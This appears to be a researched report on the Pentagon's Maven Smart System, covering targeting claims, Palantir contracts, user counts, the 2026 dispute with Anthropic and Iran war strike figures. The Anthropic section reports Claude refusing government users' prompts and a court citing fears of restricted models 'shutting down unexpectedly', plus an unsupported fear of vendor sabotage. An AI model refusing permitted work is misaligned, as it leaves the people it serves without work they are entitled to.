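The best-known evidence that MSS saves labor comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. The corps now runs them three times a year, according to the Department of War. Participants find possible targets, vet them, assign them to units and fire at them, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets. In the December 2025 exercise, a rocket-launcher unit received targeting data through MSS while it practiced deploying from a C-17 transport plane.

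Probasco and her colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the exercises between June 2023 and February 2024. They interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and attended a development exercise. Probasco reported that the corps, using MSS, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which handled targets that forces had to strike quickly or lose. She wrote that the Iraq cell is widely considered the most efficient such cell in US military history. The corps' cell had about 20 people, while the Iraq cell could draw on more than 2,000.

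"Match" is vague, because the study gives no number of targets per hour, time per target or error rate for either cell. In a summary on its page for *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024), CSET claims that the corps can "target artillery just as efficiently" as the best unit in recent American history. The comparison therefore seems to concern how efficiently a staff processes targets for artillery. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the work began, judged the project by targeting efficiency, so the Army may well have had figures. But Probasco thought it inappropriate to publish details of an operational system, and without them outsiders cannot check the claim.

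The staff numbers are also hard to compare. Probasco counts 20 people "in" the corps's cell but writes that the Iraq cell "benefitted from" its 2,000, which could include staff who supported it from elsewhere. Palantir engineers worked beside the corps's soldiers during exercises, and at least 21 companies contributed software or AI to MSS. It is unclear whether the 20 include any Palantir engineers or other companies' staff.

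Even a perfect count would not isolate the effect of MSS. Communications, satellites and other military software had also improved in the two decades between the Iraq war and the study. The Iraq cell also faced an enemy who hid, moved and shot back, whereas in an exercise the Army sets up the targets itself. And a cell can process targets quickly while choosing worse ones, which a comparison of efficiency would not measure.

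Even if the estimate is far off, a hundredfold difference in staff suggests that MSS greatly reduces the work of moving a target through a headquarters. The comparison is not evidence that the resulting strikes are more accurate or that civilians are safer.

Later claims about speed have similar gaps. General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps said in August 2024 that the corps could complete a "target pass" in under one minute, C4ISRNet reported. MeriTalk (2024), covering his speech, described the original exercise as a sequence in which staff take in data, use AI to identify possible targets and pass them digitally to a shooter. The one-minute figure might cover that whole sequence or only the final handover.

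Army leaders hope to eventually make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the decisions equally and each worked alone, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. In practice, only some of the 20 would have the authority to approve a strike, so those people would have much less time per decision. The Army could reach this rate only if most questions about a target were resolved, by staff or with software, before it reached the person responsible, or if commanders approved targets in groups.

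### Informing commanders and commanding forces

Officials sometimes describe MSS as a tool for situational awareness and sometimes as one for command and control. Situational awareness is knowing where friendly and enemy forces are and what is happening around them. Command and control is the exercise of a commander's authority over assigned forces. A system that supports it also has to send orders to the right units and report whether they have acted.

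When MSS carries the order itself, the crew can receive the same coordinates that the analyst marked. If MSS only displayed information, an officer would see the car and the Stryker on the map, then radio the Stryker's unit or type an order into another program. Sending the order through MSS is faster and avoids copying mistakes, but it also removes a moment when a second person might have noticed that the coordinates were wrong. It also makes a failure harder to work around, because a headquarters that loses only its map can still give orders by its usual means, while one that loses the system carrying its orders needs another way to send them that its staff have already practiced.

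The services describe MSS differently. According to an Army article, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026), MSS processes imagery and video to improve situational awareness and speed up decisions. It also automates work that soldiers used to do in older software such as the Command Post Computing Environment. The U.S. Marine Corps goes further and calls MSS a "mission command application", with a fully digital workflow from the sensor to the shooter. Feinberg's memo said the new program is meant to give commanders the command and control "necessary to fight and win wars", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The department's 2027 budget documents also describe a plan to bring "software-centric C2 onto a single pane of glass", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026).

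In targeting, MSS users can already see a target and order a strike on it from the same screen. The authority still belongs to a commander, and the software transmits the decision. Outside targeting, the public evidence is mostly about collecting information. Stanley said at the event Defense One covered that the department was adding data on supplies, unit readiness and budgets. The Marine Corps now requires units to send situation reports through an app in MSS, according to DefenseScoop's coverage page, *Maven Smart System*. These additions give headquarters more information about their forces, but a commander who wants to move a brigade or redirect a convoy also needs to get the orders to it.

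MSS can deliver an order only to people whose networks and clearances allow them to receive it, a limit that better software will not remove. GAO found in 2025 that overly restrictive data classification was significantly hindering the sharing of command-and-control information. The officials leading CJADC2 told the auditors that solving this and other critical challenges was beyond their purview.

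## 2024 and 2025: the contracts grow and the system spreads

At the beginning of 2024 MSS was still a prototype, and only a few hundred people at the combatant commands had licenses. By September 2025 the Pentagon had signed a production contract for it, opened it to all the armed services and bought a license for the whole Marine Corps. The Pentagon had by then obligated about $363 million under its two main MSS contracts, roughly a quarter of the contract ceilings that press reports usually use to measure this growth.

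### The production contract of May 2024

On 29 May 2024 the Pentagon announced a contract with Palantir for up to $480 million, running until 28 May 2029. The Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, solicited one bid and received one, according to *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024), the Department of Defense's list of that day's large awards. The contract has firm fixed prices, so Palantir receives the agreed price for each order regardless of its costs.

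*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) named the Army as the customer for the award, while Palantir named the CDAO. The Army's contracting office signed the contract and the CDAO funds it, according to *W911QX24D0012*, a page on HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records.

The official notice also confusingly described the contract as being for the MSS "prototype". The government's description, which HigherGov reproduces, calls it a production follow-on to a successful prototype agreement. Palantir had competed with other companies for the original pilot, but there was only one bid in 2024 because the Army justified the award as a follow-on and did not hold a new competition.

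The first order under the contract was worth $153 million and paid for licenses from 1 June 2024. It covered the Joint Staff and five combatant commands: Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation. Palantir's Shannon Clark told reporters that these commands would have "essentially no user limit", according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands poised to scale targeting capabilities via Palantir’s Maven system*. Clark expected thousands of users, from intelligence analysts on remote islands to leaders in the Pentagon. Until then the licenses had numbered in the hundreds, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*.

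The CDAO gave Palantir a separate $33 million prototype agreement to connect other companies' software, and the government's own, to a shared data environment that the government owns and Palantir operates. Palantir thus became the host for outside developers, some of whom might want to compete with it.

### A second contract for the armed services

The May contract served joint headquarters, which draw their staff from several services. In September 2024 the Army Research Laboratory awarded Palantir another five-year contract, worth up to $99.8 million, which opened MSS to the individual services, namely the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps. The contract tracker Federal Compass dates the award to 18 September. The Army's office at Aberdeen again handled the purchase, which covers user licenses, software support and hardware until 24 September 2029, according to the award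 notice in Defense Daily.

By 15 September 2025, about one year into this five-year contract, the department had obligated 71 percent of its limit, or $70.7 million. That figure comes from Voidly's *PALANTIR USG INC — Department of Defense* (2026), a copy of a record in USAspending, the government's public spending database. The contract was far closer to its ceiling than the larger one, though it attracted much less press attention.

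### Why the Army raised the ceiling after one year

On 20 May 2025 the Army raised the ceiling of the first contract by $795 million, to $1.275 billion, without changing the end date. According to the award notice, which ClearanceJobs reprinted in *DEFENSE CONTRACTS VALUED AT $7.5 MILLION AND ABOVE*, the increase was for software licenses, and funding would again be determined with each order.

DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reports two explanations from officials for the increase. A defense official said the combatant commands were using MSS more "to command and control dynamic operations", so the CDAO and the Army had increased capacity. An Army official anticipated further demand and said that having the contract in place ahead of time would let offices get licenses faster and more efficiently. "No acquisition decisions have been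 made," the Army official added. Officials would not say which units were likely to get the new licenses first.

Federal spending records help show how urgent the increase was. By 15 September 2025, four months later, the department had obligated $292.7 million on the contract's first order, according to Voidly. HigherGov gives the same amount and puts the order's full value at $328.9 million. (Its page summary lists the larger figure as the amount obligated, but the detailed figures below it do not support that.) The total was presumably lower in May, so the Army still had at least $150 million left under the old ceiling when it raised it.

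The first order covers two years, to the end of May 2026, for $328.9 million, or about $164 million a year. At that rate, the original $480 million would have run out after slightly less than three years, and the full five years to 2029 would have cost about $822 million. The Army would therefore have needed roughly $340 million of the increase just to keep buying at the same pace, which left about $450 million for growth. With the new ceiling, the Pentagon could order about $315 million a year in the last three years, nearly double the earlier rate.

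This estimate is rough because the order may have grown during its term as new users joined. It still suggests that the first ceiling was low from the start and that a sudden rise in demand was not the only reason for the increase.

### What the growth from $480 million to $1.3 billion measures

The increase from $480 million to $1.3 billion raised only the limit on what the Army could order over the same five years. Four months later, obligations stood at 23 percent of the new maximum. Some reports, however, treated the ceiling as money that Palantir would receive. *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (Maher, 2025) called it spending in the headline, and Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* credited the company with "nearly $1.3 billion in business".

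The $1.3 billion ceiling suggests how much officials thought they might want to buy, though they had reason to set it high, since an unused ceiling costs nothing and a low one means another contract change. It does not show what the department budgets for MSS each year. It also does not measure the growth of MSS as a whole, because it excludes the services' contract and the NGA's $28 million purchase in 2025.

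The department named MSS in its notices in May 2024, when the Army awarded the contract, and again a year later, when the Army raised the ceiling. These notices contradict CSIS's statement that the contract did not include MSS work until the fall of 2025.

### The Army's enterprise agreement

On 31 July 2025 the Army signed a much larger agreement with Palantir, for up to $10 billion over as long as ten years. It covers the company's commercial products in general, of which MSS is only one. The U.S. Army (2025) said the agreement would merge 75 contracts into one. Palantir was the prime contractor on 15 of them, and the other 60 were related contracts. Buying directly removes resellers' fees, and the Army gets volume discounts. Other parts of the DOD can also buy through the agreement.

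The Army said the $10 billion was the agreement's maximum potential value and did not commit it to buy anything. It awarded the agreement without competition, on the grounds that only one company could provide the products, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039*. Four months earlier, the Army had canceled plans for another $10 billion software contract. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) described the timing as a sign that the Army was deliberately changing how it buys information technology.

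The two MSS contracts seem to have stayed outside the agreement at first. The department was still recording changes to its orders under both in mid-September 2025, and Feinberg ordered their transfer in March 2026. The Army Sustainment Command had already bought MSS through the agreement in January 2026, with a one-year order worth up to $3.2 million, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC26F0043*.

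The table compares the three contracts. All the contracting offices belong to the Army Contracting Command.

| Award | Contracting office | Ceiling | End date | Main users | Obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Aberdeen, Maryland | $480 million; $1.275 billion from May 2025 | May 2029 | Combatant commands and Joint Staff | $292.7 million by September 2025 |
| September 2024 | Aberdeen, Maryland | $99.8 million | September 2029 | The armed services | $70.7 million by September 2025 |
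| July 2025 | Rock Island, Illinois | $10 billion, for all Palantir commercial products | July 2035 | Army and other DOD offices | $13.8 million by August 2025 |

The last figure dates from only three weeks after the Army signed the agreement, so it is weak evidence of eventual use. Adding the three ceilings together would also be misleading, because an office that moves its MSS orders to the enterprise agreement no longer needs the room left under the older contracts, and most of the $10 billion may go to other Palantir software.

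### NATO and the Marine Corps

NATO bought its own version, Maven Smart System NATO, in the first half of 2025. It supports Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's military operations. The deal was between NATO and Palantir, so it does not count toward the ceilings on the American contracts. Member countries can also buy the software for their own forces. Poland did so in November 2026, paying about $300 million for five years of access (Weeks, 2026, *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*).

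The Marine Corps completed its purchase on 15 August 2025. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) describes an enterprise license that gives all marines access to MSS, from small combat units to the bases and schools that support them. Marines in the field had asked for the software, and the service had a contract within five months, which is very fast by the standards of the Pentagon's budget cycle. Marines had already tried the software in that year's Balikatan exercise, and the I Marine Expeditionary Force, one of their large formations, had used it while recertifying as a joint headquarters.

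All marines would have access, though not all would necessarily use it. The Marine Corps planned to extend licenses to the tactical level within each major command of the combat forces, while supporting organizations would use theirs for training, testing and helping deployed units remotely. The Marine Corps did not give a price. The Army Research Laboratory took part in the purchase, so the Marine Corps may have bought its license through the laboratory's 2024 contract, which would help explain why orders under that contract rose so quickly.

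### How many people use it

User numbers are less certain than the contract figures, partly because people have counted different things. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, put the number of Maven users in the "tens of thousands" when he urged the House Armed Services Committee to provide more money in 2024, according to a news report on LexisNexis.

In May 2025 the NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, gave a more precise count. He confirmed to DefenseScoop that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January. Maven would have had about 10,000 active users at the start of the year, which is hard to reconcile with Sankar's claim. Sankar may have also counted people who had accounts but didn't use them.

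Whitworth's figure, too, covered more than MSS. It counted Maven users across more than 35 software tools belonging to the services and combatant commands, on networks at three security levels. The total could therefore include an analyst who saw the NGA's computer-vision detections in another program and had never opened MSS.

CSIS's estimate of about 80,000 users in 2026 is an extrapolation, not a count. CSIS treated the official figure of 20,000 users, which covers Maven as a whole, as the number of MSS users. It then applied Palantir's claim that the number of MSS users has doubled every six months for more than two years. Two doublings in the year after May 2025 bring 20,000 to 80,000.

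The result also depends heavily on the growth rate. From the same starting point, doubling every nine months would give about 50,000 users after a year, while doubling every four months, close to the pace Whitworth described for early 2025, would give 160,000. Harper reported in 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel were using MSS, so 80,000 was probably at least the right order of magnitude.

The 2024 contract began with five combatant commands, and by 2026 all 11 were using the software. The published user totals would not distinguish a targeting officer who works in MSS all day from someone who opens it once a month to file a report.

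The first order set no practical limit on users at the commands it covered, so they could add people at no extra charge while it lasted. Active Maven users more than doubled in the first five months of 2025. If the order's original $153 million paid for the first year, the increase to $328.9 million left about $176 million for the second, only 15 percent more. But as a command relies more on the software, Palantir gains a stronger position in negotiating the next order.

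## The dispute with Anthropic and the language model inside Maven

Until 2026 the language-model tools in MSS depended on Anthropic's Claude. On 27 February 2026, ten days before Feinberg signed his memo, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon was therefore committing to MSS for the long term while removing the model behind the platform's newest features.

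### How Claude came to run inside MSS

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models within Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), through which MSS uses language models. TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024) reprints the announcement. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), Claude would run on Amazon's servers in a Palantir system rated Impact Level 6. Impact Level 6 is the Pentagon's cloud-security rating for information classified up to secret. The companies expected officials to use Claude to process large amounts of data, review documents and make better-informed decisions when time was short.

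From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, again through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the CDAO made a direct agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years, to bring AI into work across the department. These details come from the largely undisputed history of the relationship in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude seems to have been included in MSS under Anthropic's arrangement with Palantir, not under the direct agreement. In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon complained about a use of Claude that was permitted under Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor".

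Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the department's users typed.

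The features of MSS that officials have publicly described did not break these terms, because a person approves each target. CSIS cites reports that the Pentagon used Claude through MSS in the war with Iran, and through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic did not ask the Pentagon to stop either use. They disagreed about what the department might want to do later, and who would decide. If the department automated more of the steps between detection and strike, the limit on autonomous warfare could start to affect MSS directly.

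### From "any lawful use" to a designation

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified AI tools, rather than over Maven. In the fall of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on the platform and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Starting on 4 December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand in an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

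Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access.

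At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

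Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered all its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or through another contractor. By law, these include systems used for intelligence and for the command and control of forces. MSS is used for both, so even on the narrowest reading, Palantir had to remove Claude.

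### What each side argued

Hegseth mainly argued that the armed forces answer to elected officials and must obey the law, so a supplier that adds its own limits is taking part in decisions nobody elected it to make. In his post he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The limits also posed a practical problem, because "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are not precise terms, and someone would have to decide in the middle of an operation whether a particular use fell under them. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer with minutes to act would have to get the company's approval first.

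In his memo of 2 March, the government's main justification for the designation, Michael also wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, that the model could "drift" as the company added new data, and that the department would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party. He complained that Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press and that, during active operations, its leadership had questioned a use of Claude that the company's own terms clearly permitted.

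Anthropic denied that it wanted a say in operations. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a specific operation. He told Michael that both limits came from what the company knew about how its models behave and fail. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

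Anthropic had a stronger case for its limit on autonomous weapons than for its limit on surveillance, because a manufacturer usually knows better than its customer what its product cannot safely do. The surveillance limit depended more on a view of what the law should forbid, and Hegseth could fairly argue that elected officials should decide what the law forbids. Anthropic could reply that no company has to sell a product for every legal purpose.

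The evidence in Lin's court gave little support to Michael's fear of sabotage. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model after handing it over, and the government did not rebut this. A deployed model does not change on its own, and any new version is a separate model that the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The complaint about the operation Michael mentioned rested on a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

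Refusals are a more plausible danger, because a model's training can lead it to decline a request without anyone at the company intervening. The government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. Because staff there were using the general commercial model, not Claude Gov, the incident is weak evidence about the version in MSS, though any military buyer would want to test for the same fault.

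### The lawsuits and the memo of 9 March

Anthropic filed its lawsuits on Monday 9 March, the same day that Feinberg signed the MSS memo. It petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, shortly after noon, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex's *Anthropic petitions for review of US supply chain risk designation* (2026) confirms that the company also sued in federal court in California that day.

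| Date in 2026 | Dispute with Anthropic | MSS |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth requires "any lawful use" clauses | |
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude; Hegseth announces the designation | |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination | |
| 5 March | Chief information officer orders removal within 180 days | |
| 9 March | Anthropic files both lawsuits | Feinberg signs the memo |
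| 20 March | | Reuters first reports the memo |
| 26 March | California court grants a preliminary injunction | |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation | Memo's deadline for moving MSS oversight to the CDAO |

The shared date is very probably a coincidence. Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on the Wednesday before and sued on the third working day afterwards, although the law allowed 60 days for the Washington petition, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. It is very unlikely that Anthropic was reacting to the memo, which the press did not report for another 11 days. Feinberg's memo gave several offices new duties and deadlines, which usually take officials more than a morning to draft. The dates in the last row of the table also match, and there is no reason to think the judges considered the MSS schedule.

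The wider dispute, already public for ten days, is harder to rule out as an influence on Feinberg, though no official appears to have said it was one. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the memo, and neither reported any mention of Anthropic in it. The Reuters story, as carried by Aaj News, mentions Claude only as "one potential complication" for wider use of Maven. If Feinberg had acted because of the dispute, he would probably have included instructions for replacing Claude in MSS. Those instructions came separately, in the chief information officer's order of 5 March, and covered the whole department.

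The two decisions more likely had a common cause. Hegseth's January strategy was meant to get AI into military use quickly and on the department's own terms, and both the contract clause and the decision to fund MSS permanently fit that aim. The war with Iran, which began at the end of February, made both matters more urgent. Troops were using MSS heavily, and Michael treated Anthropic's questions about Claude as more serious because they came during active operations. Michael was also involved in both matters: he had negotiated with Amodei, and according to CSIS, Feinberg told him in the memo to study a permanent home for MSS. This evidence is circumstantial, and it explains why the two decisions came in the same month better than why either was made.

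The dispute affected how the department carried out Feinberg's order. The department had until 1 September to remove Claude and until 30 September to make Maven a program of record, so the same people had to replace the platform's language model while they reorganized its management and funding.

### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws, which have different procedures for judicial review, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. One is section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed after becoming concerned in 2010 about attacks on military networks through the global technology supply chain. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that act go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

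Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in California on 26 March, in a 43-page ruling that criticized the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). But on 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

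The Washington decision mattered more to the Pentagon's contractors, because one valid designation was enough to keep Claude out of their work on national security systems. MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026) reports that on 17 April Anthropic asked the department to rescind the designation. The department evidently declined, and the litigation continued.

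Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, exactly six months after the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and found for Anthropic on most of its claims. In her view, the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. She also found that the law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company. The government conceded procedural errors. The law requires it to determine that no milder measures were reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in its records about which ones it had considered.

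Lin also pointed to behavior that was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security under the Defense Production Act. Michael had kept negotiating with the company after calling it an unacceptable threat. According to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April.

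Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The opinion also mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. Katsas described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

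Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a supply chain risk. Its summary is almost certainly missing a "not", since that argument would have been a reason to join the majority.

Both rulings can stand, since they apply different laws and a California trial court is not bound by the D.C. Circuit. But the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority found that it had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Michael's memo gives some support to each reading, because he lists both the restrictive terms and the hostility in the press. The majority's argument about refusals is more persuasive than Michael's original fear of remote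 interference. But that argument would apply to any model trained to refuse some requests, and it does not explain Hegseth's much wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Reuters reported that the company has said the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

The outcome matters less for MSS. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and that her final order preserved that freedom. A complete victory for Anthropic would therefore make it lawful for Palantir and the Pentagon to put Claude back into the software, but would not require them to.

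### Replacing Claude

Claude stayed in MSS for a time after the designation. In its March report on Feinberg's memo, Bloomberg Government said the platform had integrated Claude and was widely used against Iran. Anthropic's lawyers called it contradictory to ban a supplier as a security risk while requiring it to keep supplying for six months. The Pentagon had no replacement for Claude ready. According to CSIS, Michael later said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models in its classified systems.

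OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all agreed to provide their models on classified networks, CSIS reports. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that on 8 June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved, and that everything involving MSS or Palantir had moved "months ago".

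Michael did not say when MSS switched. If "months ago" means at least two months, it had switched by about 10 July, roughly four months after the removal order. It may have done so earlier, since Palantir's systems were ahead of the rest. Four months is quick for the Pentagon, but a commander who needs the tool during a war would find it slow.

The rest of the department missed its deadline. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, in a story that also appeared in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, gives the original deadline as the end of August and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It describes the delay as about two months, but the BBC's report came about five weeks after the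 end of August. The removal took about seven months from order to completion.

At least two companies' models now serve MSS. Michael said that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude. He said it now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said users who build AI applications choose among the models themselves. He was speaking of the department as a whole, so it is unclear whether Google's models and Nemotron are available in MSS.

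Sankar also said that the change had no operational impact. He and Michael both had reasons to describe it as painless, and neither offered test results. Michael's comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. Troops were judging new versions of ChatGPT against whatever version of Claude had been on the classified network, and Anthropic could hardly have updated it after March. A useful test would give the old and new models the same intelligence reports and count the errors in their summaries.

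Michael acknowledged in September that relying solely on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. The department now intends to keep several models available at once. That should make it easier to drop one, although users still access every model in MSS through Palantir's software.

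## Maven in the Iran war and the evidence on its accuracy

US forces were using MSS in the war with Iran while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over the platform's language model. Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign, began on 28 February 2026. Officials have given fairly consistent counts of the targets struck, but there is much less evidence about how many of those strikes depended on MSS, and even less about how often the software or its users made mistakes.

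### What the target counts measure

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a Pentagon briefing on 2 March that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. This is the best-known figure, but it counts the targets that the whole force struck, not those that MSS found.

Other writers kept the number but changed what it counted. India TV (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported that the military used an AI system to "identify and strike" nearly 1,000 targets on the first day. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* credits Maven with "processing" 1,000 targets. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets from inside MSS. These versions are hard to reconcile. If the software had suggested about 1,000 targets and US forces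 had struck more than 1,000, people would have rejected almost none of its suggestions. More likely, writers applied the number of targets struck to earlier steps in the process.

CSIS is more careful and writes that the United States used MSS "to help strike" the targets. But "help" could mean that MSS found a target, displayed one that analysts had found years before, or only passed on the order.

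Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that, according to DOD officials, the military used the software to find and bomb over 2,000 separate targets in the first 96 hours of the war. The officials make a stronger claim here by crediting Maven with both finding and striking the targets, but they do not say how many were new to analysts. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* gives a slightly lower count of nearly 2,000 targets, hit with more than 2,000 munitions in the first 100 hours. The difference is small, and may come from someone confusing targets with munitions.

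Cameron Stanley of the CDAO said that the operation "leveraged" MSS for strikes on "13,000 targets in 38 days" over the whole campaign, Breaking Defense reported. Vision of Humanity gives a count of more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April, which it attributes to Central Command, the command that ran the campaign. In May, Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that US forces had used 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept (2026). That is about one munition per target, although forces often use several on one site. A "target" in these counts may therefore often be a single aim point, such as one building on a base, in which case a large base would count many times.

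Officials have described the software's role in general terms. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Terrill reports that officials also said the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked about Maven's performance in the war. Al-Monitor wrote that one could assume Maven had played a central role in the pace of the strikes, which is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement.

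### The claim of a tenfold increase

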